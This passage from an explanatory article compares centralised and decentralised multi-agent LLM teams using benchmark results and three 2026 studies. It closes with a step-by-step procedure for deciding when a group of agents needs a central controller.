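| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 33.2% |

Neither structure is consistently better, and the task matters far more. Kim and colleagues also estimated how much extra work coordination failures caused. On a scale where a single agent scores 1, centralised teams scored 4.4, decentralised teams 7.8, and agents that worked without any communication 17.2. The score did not significantly predict success once the researchers accounted for other factors, so these differences are weaker evidence for central checking than they appear.

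*Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (Peng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 settings ranging from full centralisation to full decentralisation. In five of six comparisons, an intermediate setting had a higher average accuracy than both extremes. However, 13 of the 15 settings were intermediate. If all 15 were equally good and differed only by chance, an intermediate one would still come first about 87% of the time, or in about five of six comparisons. The result is therefore weak evidence that intermediate settings are better.

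*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that most such comparisons can't separate the effect of the team's structure from the effect of giving some agents more information. The early work on climate control had the same problem. A fair test would give both kinds of team the same information.

### A procedure for choosing

Someone who has to decide whether a group needs a central controller can go through these steps:

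1. State the property exactly, with a threshold if it concerns efficiency. "Close to optimal" could mean within 1% or within a third, and a known theorem may already cover the weaker version.
2. Choose a check that fits what is known about the agents. If their programs are known and fixed, check the whole group. If only their goals are known, check the equilibria and find out how the agents will settle on the same one. If nothing is known, find out what the agents under your control can guarantee by themselves.
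3. If the check fails, look for the smallest change that would fix the problem, such as a barrier, a traffic light, a toll or a filter. Then repeat the check with the change in the model.
4. If no such change works, identify what the controller would contribute. If it only has better information, try giving the agents that information. If it only prevents simultaneous decisions, a rule about who decides first may be enough. The case for a controller is strongest if the best plan depends on the whole system and asks some agents to accept a worse result.
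5. Find out whether anyone can enforce the commands. If the agents can ignore them, treat the commands as recommendations and check whether following them is an equilibrium. If it isn't, add penalties that make it one, or assume that some agents will disobey and check the property again.
6. Verify the controller together with the agents and their connections, including what happens when messages get lost. Give it control only where the property requires it. Keeping a narrow road clear may take a controller for that one street, but the cars can still choose their own routes through the rest of the city.
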